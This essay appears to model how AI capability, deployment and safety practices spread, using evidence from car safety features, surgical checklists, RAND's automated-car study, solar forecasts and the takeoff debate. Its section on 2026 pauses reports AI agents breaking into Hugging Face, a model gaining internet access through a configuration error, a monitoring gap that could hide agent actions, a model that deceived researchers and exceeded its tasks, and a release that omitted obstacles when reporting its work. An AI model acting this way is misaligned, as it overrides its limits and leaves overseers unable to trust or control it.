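Each of the first three features takes 38 or 39 years to reach 95 per cent of cars, mostly because people keep their cars for a long time. The National Safety Council puts the average age of an American passenger vehicle at 12.8 years. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) calculates that replacing 240 million cars at 10 million a year would take 24 years, even if every new car had a feature from the first day.

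AI developers can update a hosted model for all its users at once, so the share of new car models is a better comparison. Automatic braking was standard on 6 per cent of new models in 2015 and 78 per cent in 2023. Rear cameras went from 10 per cent in 2011 to 98 per cent in 2023. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, both have a logistic speed of about 0.5, so automatic braking spread about as fast under the voluntary pledge as rear cameras did under the law. But a federal safety agency helped to negotiate the pledge, and carmakers may have expected a law if they refused.

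The headlights had neither, and the share of new models with them as standard peaked at 15 per cent in 2015, fell until 2020, and then recovered. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that good ordinary headlights may have made them less necessary. *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*, from IIHS, the insurance industry body that runs the institute, had forecast that by 2023 10 per cent of cars on the road would have the headlights and 24 per cent would have automatic braking. The actual shares were 7 and 28 per cent. Errors of 3 or 4 points over about five years are small, but the forecasts were easier to make because most of the cars of 2023 were already on the road.

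The institute's model assumes every feature will eventually reach 100 per cent of cars, although the institute acknowledges that none ever has. This hardly matters to the institute, which mainly wants to know when most cars will have a feature. It would matter much more for dangerous AI, where the last 5 per cent without a safety practice could cause most of the harm.

Having a feature also doesn't guarantee that it works. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that automatic braking has worked less well at night, and that how well it detects pedestrians in the dark still varies considerably between models.

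### A checklist that spread faster than its benefits

Surgical safety checklists can spread much faster because they need no new equipment. The World Health Organization launched one in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients in eight hospitals that introduced it. By July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of such checklists.

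*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) then compared death rates at 101 Ontario hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist. The rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. If the checklist had worked as well as in the first study, the rate would have fallen to about 0.38 per cent. The hospitals in the first study may have been more committed, or staff elsewhere may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt.

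AI safety frameworks carry the same risk. A law could raise the share of developers with a framework (*b*) to nearly 100 per cent within two years, while the harm avoided per developer (*e*) falls because the new adopters do only what the law requires.

### Forecasting a handful of developers

AI companies could adopt safety practices much faster than hospitals or carmakers, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI, while hospitals and car models number in the hundreds. Six chief executives can quickly sign an agreement that may cover most of the AI people use, though they can drop it just as quickly.

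Smooth adoption curves are also misleading when there are few developers. With nine, each developer's decision moves adoption by 11 percentage points. The share can fall without any developer dropping a practice. If five developers without a safety framework joined the 20 Seoul signatories, the share with a framework would drop from 60 to 48 per cent.

Safety practices could spread more slowly in AI than they did in cars. Engineers have agreed tests for whether a car protects people in a crash, but there is no equally reliable test for whether an AI system will behave safely in real use. Developers also can't recall models that people have downloaded. If a developer adopts a new safeguard in 2030, copies of its 2029 model may remain in use for years without it, just as old cars stay on the road without newer safety features.

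For the next few years, a forecaster should therefore list the developers and estimate a probability for each. Suppose by 2029 each of the five developers in the index that have frameworks has a 90 per cent chance of passing an independent audit every year, and each of the other four has a 20 per cent chance. The expected share that pass is (5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 9, or 59 per cent. If the developers decide independently, the chance that all nine pass is below 1 in 1,000. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could raise that chance to nearly 20 per cent if it made all eight American and Chinese developers comply. The ninth developer, Mistral, is French, so its chance would still be 20 per cent.

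## Combining deployment and safety practices into outcomes

A planner with one curve for AI use and another for safety practices still doesn't know how much harm to expect. That depends on how much of the use has no safeguard:

unprotected use in year *t* = D(t) × (1 − S(t))

D is deployment, measured as a share of all the use AI could eventually have. S is the share of that use covered by a safety practice. It resembles *b* in the previous section but counts uses instead of developers. The harm in a given year equals unprotected use times the amount of use at full deployment times the average harm per unprotected use.

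### Why harm can rise while safety improves

In this illustration, both curves are logistic with a ceiling of 100 per cent. Deployment has its midpoint in 2030 and a speed of 0.5 a year. The safety practice spreads later and more slowly, with a midpoint in 2034 and a speed of 0.3.

| Year | Deployment (D) | Safety practice (S) | Unprotected use | Unprotected use if S comes two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
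| 2026 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2028 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 2030 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 2032 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2033 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 2034 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 2036 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 2040 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Unprotected use more than quadruples between 2026 and 2032, although the safety practice spreads every year. If full deployment means a billion tasks a year, and an unprotected task has a 2 in a million chance of a serious error, there are about 940 serious errors in 2032 and 280 in 2040.

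Unprotected use grows as long as the yearly growth rate of deployment, 0.5 × (1 − D), is larger than the rate at which the unprotected share shrinks, 0.3 × S. In 2032, deployment grows at 13 per cent and the unprotected share shrinks at 11 per cent. In 2033, the rates are 9 and 13 per cent, so unprotected use peaks between those years.

The yearly values for the 15 years from 2026 to 2040 add up to 4.6, equivalent to 4.6 years of full deployment with no safeguards. Adopting the safety practice two years earlier cuts the total by a quarter, to 3.4, and adopting it four years earlier cuts it by nearly half, to 2.4. Faster adoption with the same midpoint helps much less. A speed of 0.5 lowers the total only to 4.4 and raises the peak to 0.53, because the steeper curve is lower in the years before the midpoint.

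Delaying deployment by two years would lower the peak by the same amount as adopting the safety practice two years earlier, but it would also delay any benefits of the technology by two years.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that risky uses are as likely to have a safeguard as harmless ones. Suppose a fifth of uses cause 80 per cent of the harm, and the safeguard works perfectly wherever people use it. In 2036 it covers 65 per cent of uses, but the harm that remains depends on which ones:

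| Who adopts the safeguard | Share of harm remaining in 2036 |
|---|---|
| The riskiest users first | 9% |
| Everyone at the same rate | 35% |
| The riskiest users last | 84% |

If the riskiest users adopt safeguards last, harm peaks in about 2036 at 80 per cent of what full deployment without safeguards would cause. The basic formula puts the peak four years earlier, at 47 per cent. Calculating risky and ordinary uses separately is therefore worthwhile, even if the forecaster has to guess the size of each group.

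The formula also assumes that safeguards keep working. A reviewer who can check AI-written code in 2030 may be unable to follow what a more capable system writes in 2038. Replacing S with ε × S accounts for this, where ε is the share of harm that the safeguard prevents. If ε is 1 in 2030 and falls by 5 per cent a year, the effective level of unprotected use is 0.48 in 2040, compared with 0.14 in the table. It then starts rising, because the safeguard keeps getting less effective after nearly everyone who will adopt it already has.

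Greater capability can also raise the harm per use. If harm per use grows by 10 per cent a year, total harm peaks in 2034 instead of 2032.

The two curves may affect each other. A serious accident could slow deployment and speed up the adoption of safeguards, while a safeguard that customers trust could speed up deployment. A sudden jump in deployment would raise the peak, because safeguards would have less time to catch up.

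### RAND's study of automated cars

Regulators of automated cars faced a similar choice between early deployment and greater safety. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared three policies that would allow consumers to use automated cars once the cars were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates deaths each year with and without automated cars. The model has more inputs than the formula for unprotected use, and the user chooses all of them. They are the growth in driving, changes in the safety of ordinary cars, when and how widely automated cars are adopted, how they affect the amount people drive, how safe they are at first and over time, and whether older ones can be upgraded. Kalra and Groves state that the model doesn't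 predict how quickly automated cars will spread or improve.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes 500 futures with different combinations of inputs. Releasing the vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in most of these futures in the near term, and in all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) gives the near term as 15 years and the long term as 30. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

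RAND describes two of the futures in detail, both running to 2070:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars reach consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before release |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

If the cars are released early, they take 40 years to account for 80 per cent of miles driven. If release is delayed until they are safer, they take only 30 years, because buyers trust them sooner. Even so, waiting saves only about half as many lives as early release.

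A much simpler calculation comes close to both totals:

lives saved in a year = deaths without automated cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

This example assumes that annual road deaths without automated cars start at 37,000 in 2020, roughly the American figure for 2016, and grow by 1 per cent a year. It also assumes that adoption rises linearly to 80 per cent and stays there, and that safety improves steadily from 10 to 90 per cent by 2035. Under these assumptions, early release saves 1.09 million lives and waiting saves 600,000.

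In the simple version, the cars save only about 50 lives in the first year after early release, because they are few and barely safer than human drivers. By 2040 they have saved about 130,000, a quarter of the total advantage. The rest comes after 2040, when the cars are equally safe under both policies but already drive 40 per cent of miles under early release. The result therefore depends more on the head start in adoption than on the lives saved by the early, imperfect cars.

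### Objections to early release

Early release has a much smaller advantage if the cars can improve without it. RAND argues that they improve through miles driven, and that small test fleets don't drive enough miles. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that waiting could lead to a similar number of deaths if safety improved quickly before widespread deployment, but considers this implausible. In the simple calculation, too, if developers could make the cars 90 per cent safer by 2025 whatever the policy, the cars would save about 1.1 million lives whether they were released in 2020 or 2025.

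Public backlash is harder to include. Kalra told RAND that a single crash, even by a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt". She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, which is more cautious than the headline result.

Suppose early release carries some chance of a backlash that permanently ends automated driving, and waiting carries none. Early release saves more lives on average only if that chance is below 47 per cent, since 0.53 × 1.1 million is about 580,000. If a backlash only postponed the cars until 2040, early release would do about as well as waiting even in the worst case. The important question is therefore whether the public would ever accept the cars again, which can't be determined from RAND's 500 futures.

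It is also unclear how a regulator would know that a car is 10 per cent safer. Mozes (2017), in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, reports that Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety offices, called the analysis "deeply speculative" partly for this reason. Test driving can't settle the question, because cars would have to drive hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability, which would take existing fleets decades or centuries (Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*).

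Deaths are so rare per mile driven that a difference in death rates takes a long time to detect. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, put American road deaths in 2024 at 39,345 over 3.3 trillion miles, or one per 84 million miles. If automated cars had a death rate 10 per cent lower, a regulator would need data from nearly 30 billion miles, including about 300 deaths, to rule out chance with 95 per cent confidence. The regulator could learn much sooner from minor crashes, but only by assuming that they predict fatal ones.

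*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a software update can introduce a major safety problem even after the data have shown an improvement. In RAND's two detailed scenarios, however, safety only improves.

Counting total deaths also leaves out who dies. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that society might reject a lower total if more cyclists died. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for cyclists, pedestrians and people in cars, as well as the total.

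Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and states that he had no influence on the report. According to the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, most optimistic predictions in this field come from people with financial interests.

### Automated driving in 2026

Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, although RAND's early scenario assumed they could. Companies instead introduced driverless taxis one city at a time. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) came closer, forecasting that widespread deployment would take at least a decade and proceed region by region.

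Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record for the state, but that nearly half of its miles there were driven without a passenger.

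A rough calculation from these figures puts automated driving far below RAND's assumption. If an average ride is 5 miles long and half of Waymo's miles are driven without passengers, 500,000 rides a week amount to about 260 million miles a year, or 0.008 per cent of American driving. A straight line to 80 per cent in 2060 would have put automated cars at 12 per cent of miles by 2026. Even an S-curve that started at 1 per cent in 2020 would have reached 2.4 per cent, about 300 times Waymo's share. Including other companies and assuming longer rides would narrow the gap, but not nearly close it.

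But growth has been much faster than in RAND's scenario. Waymo's rides increased tenfold in about two years, and four more such increases would bring its share to 80 per cent around 2034, long before RAND's date of 2060. Extending that trend would repeat Henry Adams's mistake with coal, but a forecaster who looked only at the current level would expect far too little growth.

Robotaxi deployment already shows signs of limits. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after two incidents, including one in which three cars entered a construction zone. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market. This setback was milder than the one Kalra feared, because it closed one type of road without stopping the whole service. The same month, Lyft's finance chief, Michael Brous,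 said that robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale meaningfully, according to Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*. He cited hardware and operational challenges as well as regulation and a backlash against AI, so a permissive safety rule alone probably wouldn't have produced RAND's adoption curve.

The empty miles also affect the outcome. If half of a taxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for each mile a passenger travels. A taxi that is 10 per cent safer per mile would then have 1.8 times as many crashes per passenger mile as an average car, and would have to be 50 per cent safer per mile to match it. The taxi compares better if the passenger would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, which also drives empty some of the time. Still, RAND was right to include the effect of automated cars on the amount of driving as a separate input.

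The conditions for RAND's projections were never met, so none of this refutes them. Researchers could still use the record to test the assumption that the cars need widespread deployment to improve. If robotaxis became 90 per cent safer than human drivers while driving less than 0.01 per cent of miles, the case for releasing cars early would be much weaker.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

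RAND's approach of comparing policies across hundreds of futures would work equally well for general-purpose AI, meaning systems used for many kinds of task. A policy that does better in nearly all of those futures is a safer choice than one that does better only in the forecaster's favourite scenario. The harm caused by delay is also relevant to general-purpose AI. If a medical AI system saves lives, holding it back for two years means that some patients die who would have lived, even if nobody can identify them.

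The main difficulty is measuring harm per use. Road safety researchers can count deaths per mile and compare the result with human drivers, but general-purpose AI has no settled measure that covers a wrong diagnosis, a leaked password and help with a cyberattack. The uses also change as capability grows, so last year's record may be of little help in estimating harm from the tasks people hand over this year.

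Rare disasters make it harder to estimate harm from past experience. Suppose people use AI a trillion times a year, and ordinary errors cost an average of a tenth of a penny per use, or £1 billion in total. Suppose also that each year has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing £500 billion. The expected cost of disasters is then £5 billion a year, five times the cost of ordinary errors. But there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, and anyone who estimated harm from those years would miss five sixths of the expected total.

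The formula for unprotected use is also less suitable for disasters, because attackers seek out the least protected systems. If safeguards cover 95 per cent of use and attackers move to the other 5 per cent, the risk of an attack may hardly fall. A scenario should therefore use the formula for ordinary harm and give disasters a separate yearly probability.

RAND's conclusion about waiting may then no longer hold. Suppose a one-year delay in releasing an AI system costs £20 billion in lost benefits but allows time for a safeguard against a £5 trillion disaster. The safeguard is worth £25 billion, more than the delay costs, if it lowers the chance of disaster from 1 to 0.5 per cent, but only £15 billion if it lowers the chance to 0.7 per cent. A regulator could not learn from any amount of ordinary use which of those two reductions is right.

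## Testing gradual scenarios against sudden change

In the earlier example, unprotected use rises and falls smoothly because both curves are smooth. Real technologies sometimes depart from their past trends. To allow for this, a forecaster has to decide what kind of sudden change to expect, because people use "jump" for at least four different events, and each changes a different part of the calculation.

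### Four events that people call a jump

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure far ahead of its earlier trend. The atomic bomb is an extreme case. AI Impacts' study of historical technologies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020), estimates that the bomb put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. In an AI scenario, a discontinuity adds a single jump to the projected path of capabilities, after which progress may return to its old rate.

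A trend's growth rate can rise and stay higher without a sudden jump in level. If a capability score goes from gaining 8 points a year to gaining 15, it is only 7 points ahead of the old trend after one year, but 70 points ahead after ten.

Totals can be misleading evidence of sudden change, because a total can grow faster even when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If the slower company starts with 90 per cent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the faster one grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second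 and 6.6-fold in the third, and its growth can never exceed tenfold a year.

An AI system that improves gradually can become useful suddenly if its users need a minimum level of reliability. Suppose settling an insurance claim takes 20 steps, and one mistake makes the result wrong. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time settles 36 per cent of claims correctly (0.95²⁰). At 98 per cent it settles 67 per cent, and at 99 per cent it settles 82 per cent. An insurer that needs 80 per cent of claims settled correctly has no use for the system until it gets about 99 per cent of steps right. In the general calculation, the number of tasks worth giving to AI (N) then jumps, although capability has hardly changed.

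Finally, the adoption curve should include breaks caused by a policy or an accident. These can change use overnight without any change in capability, as when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "large" if it is at least 100 years and "robust" if the new figure clearly departs from a well-established trend.

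| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large and robust discontinuities. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the same ten events but counts 37 trends.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, so the share that did, 12 of 38 (32 per cent), can't be the rate for an ordinary technology. It acknowledges this and treats its figures as a loose upper bound. However, it studied some trends over only a short period, so it may have missed jumps in those.

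The kind of measure also matters. AI Impacts classes 16 of the trends as features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, and 11 of these had a large discontinuity. Six trends were closer to what people wanted from the product, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and none of these had one. Six is a small sample, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Someone with enough money can build a tower far taller than anyone needs, whereas many people compete to clean cotton cheaply and adopt each small improvement. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, are probably more like the height of a building, while hours saved at work are more like cleaned cotton, so a forecaster should expect fewer jumps in hours saved.

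These counts are hard to turn into a yearly probability. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year, which implies a 1.5 per cent chance of at least one over 15 years. But AI Impacts also found that 1.4 per cent of new data points in a trend were such discontinuities. If AI sets five records a year, each a new data point, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.986⁵, or 6.8 per cent a year and 65 per cent over 15 years. The yearly rate is low partly because some trends include centuries when little happened, and the rate per record is high partly because of how AI Impacts chose the trends. Neither is a good estimate for AI, and the gap between them shows that history does little to narrow the range.

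### A smaller unit for AI

A century of progress is also too large a unit for measuring sudden change in AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index combines AI systems' results on nearly 40 benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. If scores rise by 15 points a year, even a ten-year discontinuity would require one system to score 150 points more than expected. The best score rose by only about 35 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A single AI release could therefore transform an industry without counting as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

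The method still works if the forecaster counts in months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 136.4 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and 142.3 for its o1 just over three months later. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, that 5.9-point gain would have taken about nine months, so o1 was about six months early. The margins of error are several points wide, so the true lead could easily have been a few months shorter or longer.

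The forum analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* finds a lead of similar size for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but gives two reasons for caution. Anthropic may have used more computing power than its own trend would suggest, in which case later models could return towards the old pace. Anthropic may also have focused on the tests it uses internally, which would inflate the score.

### Capability between 2024 and 2026

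The index's growth rate nearly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. A September 2026 data insight from Epoch gives 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress has been fairly steady since the change.

The cause was probably the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data, checking how well each predicted the following months, and repeating the test as more data came in. On three of four measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. AI capability therefore made a small jump and then kept growing at a faster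 rate.

Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, including some that keep getting steeper, so we can't conclude from these data that the new rate is constant. The three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train heavily. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

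The April 2024 date is also less exact than it seems, because the first reasoning model in Epoch's table came out that September. The line probably starts bending early because it cannot jump to the later points. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint implies.

### A leap on one test, a steady climb on the index

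Scores on ARC-AGI-3 appear to have changed much more suddenly. The benchmark puts an AI system into simple games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules by playing. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) reports a best score of 0.50 per cent at the benchmark's release, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Both scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The rise took less than six months, during which the Epoch index should have gained about 7 points.

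Both can be true because a percentage score exaggerates progress in the middle of the scale and hides it at the ends. Epoch's mathematics index uses this formula for the chance that a system answers a question correctly:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 160, a system succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time at an ability of 153, half the time at 160, and 99.6 per cent of the time at 167. Scores on a test made up entirely of such questions would rise from near zero to near 100 per cent as the index rose by 14 points. The index keeps moving throughout because it combines easy and hard tests.

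The formula also suggests measuring progress by the odds of success instead of the percentage. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, which gives three scores to compare:

| Date | Best score | Odds of success | Growth in odds per month since the previous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.50% | 0.005 | |
| July 2026 | 30.16% | 0.43 | About 3-fold |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | 1.68 | About 2.7-fold |

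Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose about three times as fast in the last six weeks as in the four months before when measured in percentage points, but at a roughly steady rate when measured in odds. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and a score on this test isn't exactly a chance of success, but there is no sign of a jump within those months. The rise was still so fast that each point on the index would have had to more than double the odds to explain all of it. Developers may also have trained their systems for this kind of game, which would raise the scores more than the systems' general ability.

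Scores also depend on the software used to run the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory. Anyone who compared the March score with the higher September score would have counted the gain from the software change as progress in the model.

The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a gain from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in ability as a gain from 115 to 130. The size of a point on the index depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so steady progress on the index isn't necessarily steady progress in ability. A forecaster still has to find out how each gain affects performance on the tasks in the scenario.

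So far, those gains have not produced a jump in adoption. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 25 per cent in the year to October 2026. Growth was faster towards the end of that year, but it is still consistent with an S-curve. From 2024 to 2026, the assumption of gradual change therefore fits firms' use of AI much better than it fits AI's capabilities.

### Pauses and a withheld release

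Trends can also break downwards, and OpenAI had three such breaks in the second half of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as their restart date.

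In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

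OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

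All three interruptions had ended by mid-November, and their effects were too small to matter in a long-range forecast. The cancelled release delayed OpenAI's next flagship by seven weeks at most. At a rate of 15 points a year on the Epoch index, that delay equals about 2 points, which is less than the margin of error for most models. The pauses affected training, so customers could keep using the models they already had.

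The replacement was safer in only some respects. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in early tests it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round its rules, and it more often left out obstacles when describing its work. It is also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. A scenario that treated the cancellation as a lasting slowdown would have been wrong within two months. But these were short pauses by one company, so they are weak evidence of what a longer halt by several developers or a government would do.

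### Solar power forecasts, which failed without a jump

A gradual scenario can be badly wrong even when nothing changes suddenly, so testing for sudden change is not enough. According to an essay in The Economist (2024), the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2009. That year, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had 1,419 gigawatts by 2023.

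| | Period | Growth a year | Average added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 2009 to 2030 | 12% | 10.5 gigawatts |
| Actual | 2009 to 2023 | 34% | 100 gigawatts |

Growth of 34 per cent a year produces a nearly 19-fold increase over ten years. Solar capacity never grew by anything like that much in one year, but it kept growing quickly, whereas in the projection, growth slowed.

The main thing missing was feedback between price and use. The price of solar panels has historically fallen by around 20 per cent with each doubling of the total ever made. Growth from 23 to 1,419 gigawatts is nearly six doublings, which at that rate would cut the price by almost three quarters. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, whose orders make panels cheaper still. Subsidies in Germany and mass production in China sped up this process.

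In the IEA's defence, it describes its scenarios as projections rather than forecasts. Its main scenario at the time assumed that governments would not adopt new policies, but governments did adopt them. Still, many people used the figures as forecasts, and the agency's later projections were also too low for years. Even enthusiasts predicted too little growth. According to The Economist, Greenpeace predicted 921 gigawatts by 2030, a level the world passed about eight years early.

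Forecasters could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose a forecaster holds the price of AI constant and expects 25 per cent of firms to use it in 2026 and 3 per cent more each year. If every fall in price makes AI worthwhile for more small firms, the yearly gain will grow instead. Solar power shows that a smooth line needs as much justification as a jump, but not that AI adoption will follow a steep path, since a country can build panels without reorganising its offices.

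### The dispute over takeoff

The best-known argument about sudden change in AI concerns "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to transforming the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a gradual takeoff, which his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a gradual takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. At the usual rate of about 3 per cent, doubling takes 23 years.

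Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse AI system usually comes before a very powerful one. If an AI system could earn a trillion pounds, one that was half as good would also be valuable, and somebody would build and sell it earlier. Many companies are looking for such gains, so few large gains should remain for a single project to discover.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a much more abrupt change. He argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to make the next. He also points to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain eventually led to Moon landings. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build rockets, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

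They also disagree about whether there would be economic warning signs. In their published 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky argued that regulation and slow institutions could keep AI out of most of the economy until it was capable enough not to need permission. World output might then look ordinary until very late. Slow adoption by firms is therefore weak evidence against his view, even though it supports gradual forecasts of adoption.

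| Observation | Whose view it would support |
|---|---|
| AI revenue and output grow quickly for years before AI can replace most workers | Christiano |
| Several developers stay within months of one another | Christiano |
| World output doubles in four years, and only later in one | Christiano |
| One system goes far beyond its rivals after a small change in design | Yudkowsky |
| AI becomes able to run its own research while its effect on output is still small | Yudkowsky |

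The evidence so far mostly favours Christiano's view of how AI develops. AI companies already earn large revenues, and the index shows leads of months rather than decades. But both men's views allow for several more years like these, so they had trouble finding short-term bets.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his estimate of about 8 per cent that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky had put it at 16 per cent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. If those figures fairly represent the two views, someone who previously found Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views equally convincing should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. That is a modest shift, and it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics more than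 what happens when AI improves itself.

Fisher and Severini say AI forecasts differ partly for non-technical reasons, including different assumptions about how technology progresses. They describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that each technology eventually levels off, but the next one starts a steeper curve, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Reasoning models fit that description, though one example can't show that another steeper curve will follow. A planner can allow for both leveling off and a steeper curve in a scenario without settling the dispute.

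### Putting jumps into the capability path

The simplest repair is a yearly probability of a jump:

capability next year = capability this year + normal gain + jump, if one occurs

Suppose the index normally gains 15 points a year, and each year has a 5 per cent chance of a jump worth two years' progress, or 30 points. Over ten years:

| Jumps in ten years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
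| None | 60% | 150 points |
| One | 32% | 180 points |
| Two or more | 9% | 210 points or more |

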